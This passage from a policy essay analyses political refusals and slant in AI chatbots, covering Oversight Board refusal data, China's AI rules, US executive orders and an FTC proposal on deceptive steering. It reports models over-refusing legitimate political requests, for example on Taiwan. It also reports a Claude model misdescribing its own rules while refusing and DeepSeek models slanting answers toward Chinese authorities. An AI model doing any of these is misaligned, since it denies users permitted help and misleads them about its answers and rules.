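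Models may have refused to write the flyer partly because it could endanger the user. The prompt placed the protest in Saudi Arabia, for example, and didn't mention Australia, so a model might reasonably have treated the user as someone in Riyadh who could go to prison for handing out the flyer. The Board warns that people protesting in Brisbane against the Chinese government might get less help, which is plausible, but its researchers never asked for a flyer for a protest there. Models refused flyers more often than limericks, as one would expect if they were reacting partly to danger. Even so, a concern for safety would justify a warning better than a refusal, since people in Riyadh can judge for themselves what risks to take.

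Neither law nor danger easily explains the refusal rate for Taiwan. People there may criticize their government freely, yet Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten countries, above one of the restrictive ones. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5 percent of requests to criticize Taiwanese authorities, but an average of 47.5 percent for the other four permissive countries. The model has probably learned to treat anything about Taiwan as sensitive. A bias in favor of Beijing doesn't explain the refusals, because the Chinese government would hardly object to a flyer attacking Taiwan's president.

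The study also didn't include requests for flyers praising the same leaders. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether a model avoided criticism of Xi Jinping in particular or avoided him as a subject. Only the former would be a viewpoint-based restriction in the ordinary sense. DeepSeek's models offer the clearest evidence of favoritism. All 60 of DeepSeek-V3's usable responses to opinion questions about the Chinese authorities were favorable to them, as were 84 percent of DeepSeek-R1's 56. For Turkey, DeepSeek-R1's figure was 2 percent.

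If Congress required models to behave as several of these did, the law would almost certainly be unconstitutional. In *Boos v. Barry* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a Washington, D.C., rule that barred people near a foreign embassy from displaying signs that brought its government into "public odium". But no American law explains what the Board found, and users have no comparable protection against the companies.

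### Refusals and omissions about political figures

Noels and colleagues tested how models from a wider range of developers, including two in Russia, answered questions about political figures. The models date from 2024, so current ones may behave differently.

The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often when asked in Russian and when asked about people born in Russia. Many of these refusals were canned replies, probably from a separate filter. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. These results fit the idea that companies are most careful about politics at home, where they have the most to lose.

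This also happened outside authoritarian countries. With the safety filters that ordinary users get, Google's Gemini refused more often than any other Western model, and most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. Nobody supposes that the US government ordered this. Google may have feared accusations of election interference or defamation, and those fears would also be strongest in its home country.

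Baidu's chatbot Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures, but it left out information about them more often than most models did. The omission rates are less reliable than the refusal rates. Omitting a crime counted only if enough models agreed on that crime, which happened for just 9 of the 57 people born in China, so a single omission changes a model's rate by 11 percentage points. Wenxiaoyan, YandexGPT and Claude had high omission rates, but they also wrote shorter answers than the other models, which may explain some of their omissions. Most of the models came from Western companies, so the standard for what a model should mention was largely Western.

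A fairer comparison makes the same accusation against different countries. Yadav and colleagues took prompts that are sensitive in China and had a model rewrite each one for other countries, such as France, Russia and the United States. In one of their examples, Qwen 2.5 refused a question sensitive in China but answered one sensitive in France.

### China's rules on generative AI

The Chinese government's requirements for AI models are public. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require AI systems to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", as Noels and colleagues report. The measures prohibit content that promotes terrorism, violence or obscenity, which many countries restrict in some form, but they also forbid content that calls for overthrowing the socialist system, damages the country's image or undermines national unity.

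These last rules are viewpoint-based by any definition. A model may say that the socialist system has served China well but not that China should replace it. The favored side is explicit in the rules, so establishing this doesn't require comparing refusal rates.

A 2024 Chinese technical standard set a test for compliance with the rules. Developers had to assemble at least 500 questions that their model should refuse, and the model had to refuse at least 95 percent of them. They also needed at least 500 questions that it should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history and culture, and it could refuse no more than 5 percent of those. The government wants models to discuss Chinese politics in an approved way rather than avoid it, which would tend to produce fewer refusals and more slanted answers.

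The state's responsibility is much easier to establish in China than in most American cases of informal pressure, because a law identifies the forbidden content and a company that disobeys can lose the right to offer its service. A particular refusal may still have another cause, such as a gap in the model's knowledge.

The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but they also have effects abroad. The Oversight Board's researchers ran the DeepSeek models on Google's cloud service, where DeepSeek could not filter the answers, so the praise for the Chinese authorities must have come from the models themselves. An American business that downloads such a model and builds a product on it may unknowingly pass the same slant to its customers.

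### The federal order on "woke" AI

American officials have also accused AI companies of political bias, and have proposed remedies that raise their own viewpoint problems. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. In joint comments to a federal agency, the advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) point out that the order names specific ideas as objectionable: "critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism".

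An order against bias that lists only ideas associated with the left is not neutral, but it may still be lawful as a rule for government purchasing. An agency that uses a chatbot to answer the public is speaking for itself and can choose what to say. The three groups accept that the order "may well be permissible" within those limits.

A government order about the AI that agencies buy would be harder to defend if it also changed the models the public uses. Developers often sell nearly the same model to both, and may find it cheaper to retrain one model than to maintain two. This side effect alone probably wouldn't make the order unconstitutional. But the Supreme Court held in 2013 that the government could not require groups receiving money to fight AIDS to adopt a policy against prostitution as their own. A contract that required a company to remove disfavored ideas from its public products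 would face a similar objection.

Under the order, a vendor can take a less intrusive route and disclose its ideological judgments by releasing the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins.

### The FTC's theory of deception

A second order, Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, went beyond government purchasing and tried to discourage states from regulating AI. Among other things, it directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The main target was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination.

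The FTC had 90 days to act but took almost seven months. On July 1, 2026, it voted 2–0 to propose its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). FTC (2026) quotes its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as asking the public about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends". Public comments closed on July 31. At the end of August, the Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the statement as a proposal with no effective date. It is unclear whether the commission has since adopted it.

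The proposal relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids deceptive business practices. *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, explains the argument. AI companies tell customers, directly or by implication, that their systems give the best answers the technology allows. Customers believe this, and one developer found that they accept answers without further checking more than 90 percent of the time. A company that secretly steers its model toward some other goal therefore misleads them, whether it does so to satisfy a state law, avoid public criticism or promote its own politics.

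Honest mistakes would not count. Inside Privacy (2026) explains that the FTC distinguishes deliberate steering from *hallucinations*, the false statements that models produce because of their technical limits. A company could also avoid liability by telling users about its other goals, if the notice was prominent and not hidden in the terms of service.

Part of this argument is sound, since a company that promises neutrality and secretly breaks the promise has deceived its customers. The FTC has brought similar cases over false claims about AI products, including one against a company that sold a "robot lawyer". *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) observes that the legal reasoning covers companies' claims about their models, not the models' output. Under that reasoning, a company may sell a left-wing chatbot as long as it doesn't claim to be selling something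 else.

The argument is weaker when the company has made no such promise. Moriarty, a lawyer who advised the FTC's previous chair, says the statement in effect treats every AI company as having promised a model free of ideology. The FTC itself was wary of this kind of reasoning in a 1984 case about tractors that could spray hot fuel at their drivers. The manufacturer had said nothing about the danger, and the commission refused to treat silence alone as deception because almost any omission could then qualify.

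There is also little evidence about what customers expect. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF note that the statement cites no survey on the point. It does quote advertising in which xAI offers "unfiltered answers" and Anthropic calls Claude "safe, accurate, and secure", but the groups reasonably reply that these are different promises and that customers can tell them apart.

The argument against state law is the least convincing part. Colorado had already replaced the law in question by May 2026. Moriarty argues that even under the old version, a company could have obeyed both the state and federal governments by telling users what it was doing. The International Center for Law & Economics also doubts that state AI laws generally make it impossible to comply with the FTC Act.

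The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the premise that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. For example, a hiring model trained on the decisions of managers who preferred men may underrate women, and correcting that bias would make its predictions more accurate.

### Who decides what is ideological

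To prove that a company had steered its model toward an ideology, officials would have to decide what an unsteered answer looks like. They could do this for many factual questions. If a developer made its model give the wrong year for the end of the Civil War, anyone could see the error. But the question of whether affirmative action is fair has no agreed answer, and officials who called one answer accurate would be stating their own opinion.

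Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF add that no neutral version of a model exists for the developer to return to. A model fresh from its initial training is of little use to most people. To make it useful, the developer has to teach it which answers people prefer, which requires judging what makes an answer good. The groups imagine the same policy applied to newspapers. An agency would announce that readers expect the truth, and that any paper pursuing an undisclosed ideological goal must change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer. Most Americans would regard this as an attack on the press.

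The comparison with newspapers is weak in one respect, because readers usually know roughly where a newspaper stands, whereas a chatbot has no masthead or editorial page and answers each user privately. The FTC could argue that AI users therefore need more protection. That would be a good reason to make companies disclose more facts, but it doesn't make officials any better at identifying ideology.

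The statement's examples add to the suspicion. They include a developer that corrects supposed "historical injustices" in the facts and one that pursues "so-called 'equity'". Free Press' *FTC's Artificial Intelligence 'Policy Statement' Is Latest White House Effort* accuses the FTC of "picking sides". Calvert notes that all but one of the examples are hypothetical, and contrasts them with the Oversight Board's data. The FTC's theory requires deliberate steering, and the Board couldn't say whether any of the companies had acted deliberately, so the theory might not apply to what the Board found.

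Some critics share the FTC's dislike of state regulation. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agrees that state laws may violate the free-speech rights of developers and users, but questions the FTC's authority to intervene. TechFreedom (2026) argues that a model's answers are its developer's speech, and that the FTC has power only over commercial speech, such as advice about which product to buy. The Future of Free Speech's *Comments to the Federal Trade Commission* objects that the statement never defines "ideological objectives".

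A vague standard is dangerous because the people who apply it will change. A later commission with different politics could decide that a model's answers about climate change or vaccines suppressed the truth. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court said that it is not the government's job to "un-bias" private expression, and it made no exception for actual bias.

An FTC policy statement is not a law, and BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* calls it the agency's least binding tool. A company may still change its model to avoid an investigation. This could lead to more refusals, as with Missouri's letters about the ranking of presidents.

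### Slant without a refusal

The FTC is right that an undisclosed slant can do more harm than an open refusal. Suppose a user asks for the best arguments about rent control. If the model declines, the user learns nothing about rent control but knows to look elsewhere. If it gives five strong arguments on one side and two weak ones on the other, the user may think the question is settled. If the 90 percent figure applied to political questions, more than 900 of every 1,000 users who received the slanted answer would not check it.

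A slanted answer may be better than no answer. It contains some information, and a user who already knows the subject can spot what is missing. Someone who needs a flyer by this evening may be better off with a weak one than with none. Slanted answers are most dangerous for people who are new to a subject, since they can't tell what is missing and are the most likely to ask.

It can also be hard to distinguish a refusal from a slanted answer. The Oversight Board's researchers counted a flyer as a refusal if it praised its target or was neutral toward it, but a user might have thought it was just a poor flyer. And when Claude Sonnet 4 responded that it couldn't criticize any political leader, it refused openly but misdescribed its own rules. Users who believed it would have had no reason to suspect that it treated Mohammed bin Salman differently from Donald Trump.

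The Board wants companies to tell users when a law, a company policy or a government request has influenced an answer, and to name the country concerned. This would help with deliberate restrictions, but not with a slant the company hasn't noticed.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF suggest requiring companies to publish their system prompts. The text already exists, so a company would not have to describe its politics. In a 2026 study they cite, 89 percent of participants supported some disclosure of this kind. Publishing the prompts would reveal an instruction to favor one candidate, but not a preference the model had acquired in training.

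Paired prompts could reveal that kind of preference if testers judged the quality of the answers as well as counting refusals. They could ask supporters of rent control to grade the essay in favor and opponents to grade the one against, since each side knows its own best arguments. A consistent difference in the grades would suggest a slant, though one side might simply be harder to please. The three groups think that tests of AI models are still too unreliable for the law to require, but that companies could use them to support claims they already make. If a company advertised its model as even-handed and published its results, the FTC could check whether it had reported them honestly, without having to decide who is right about rent control.
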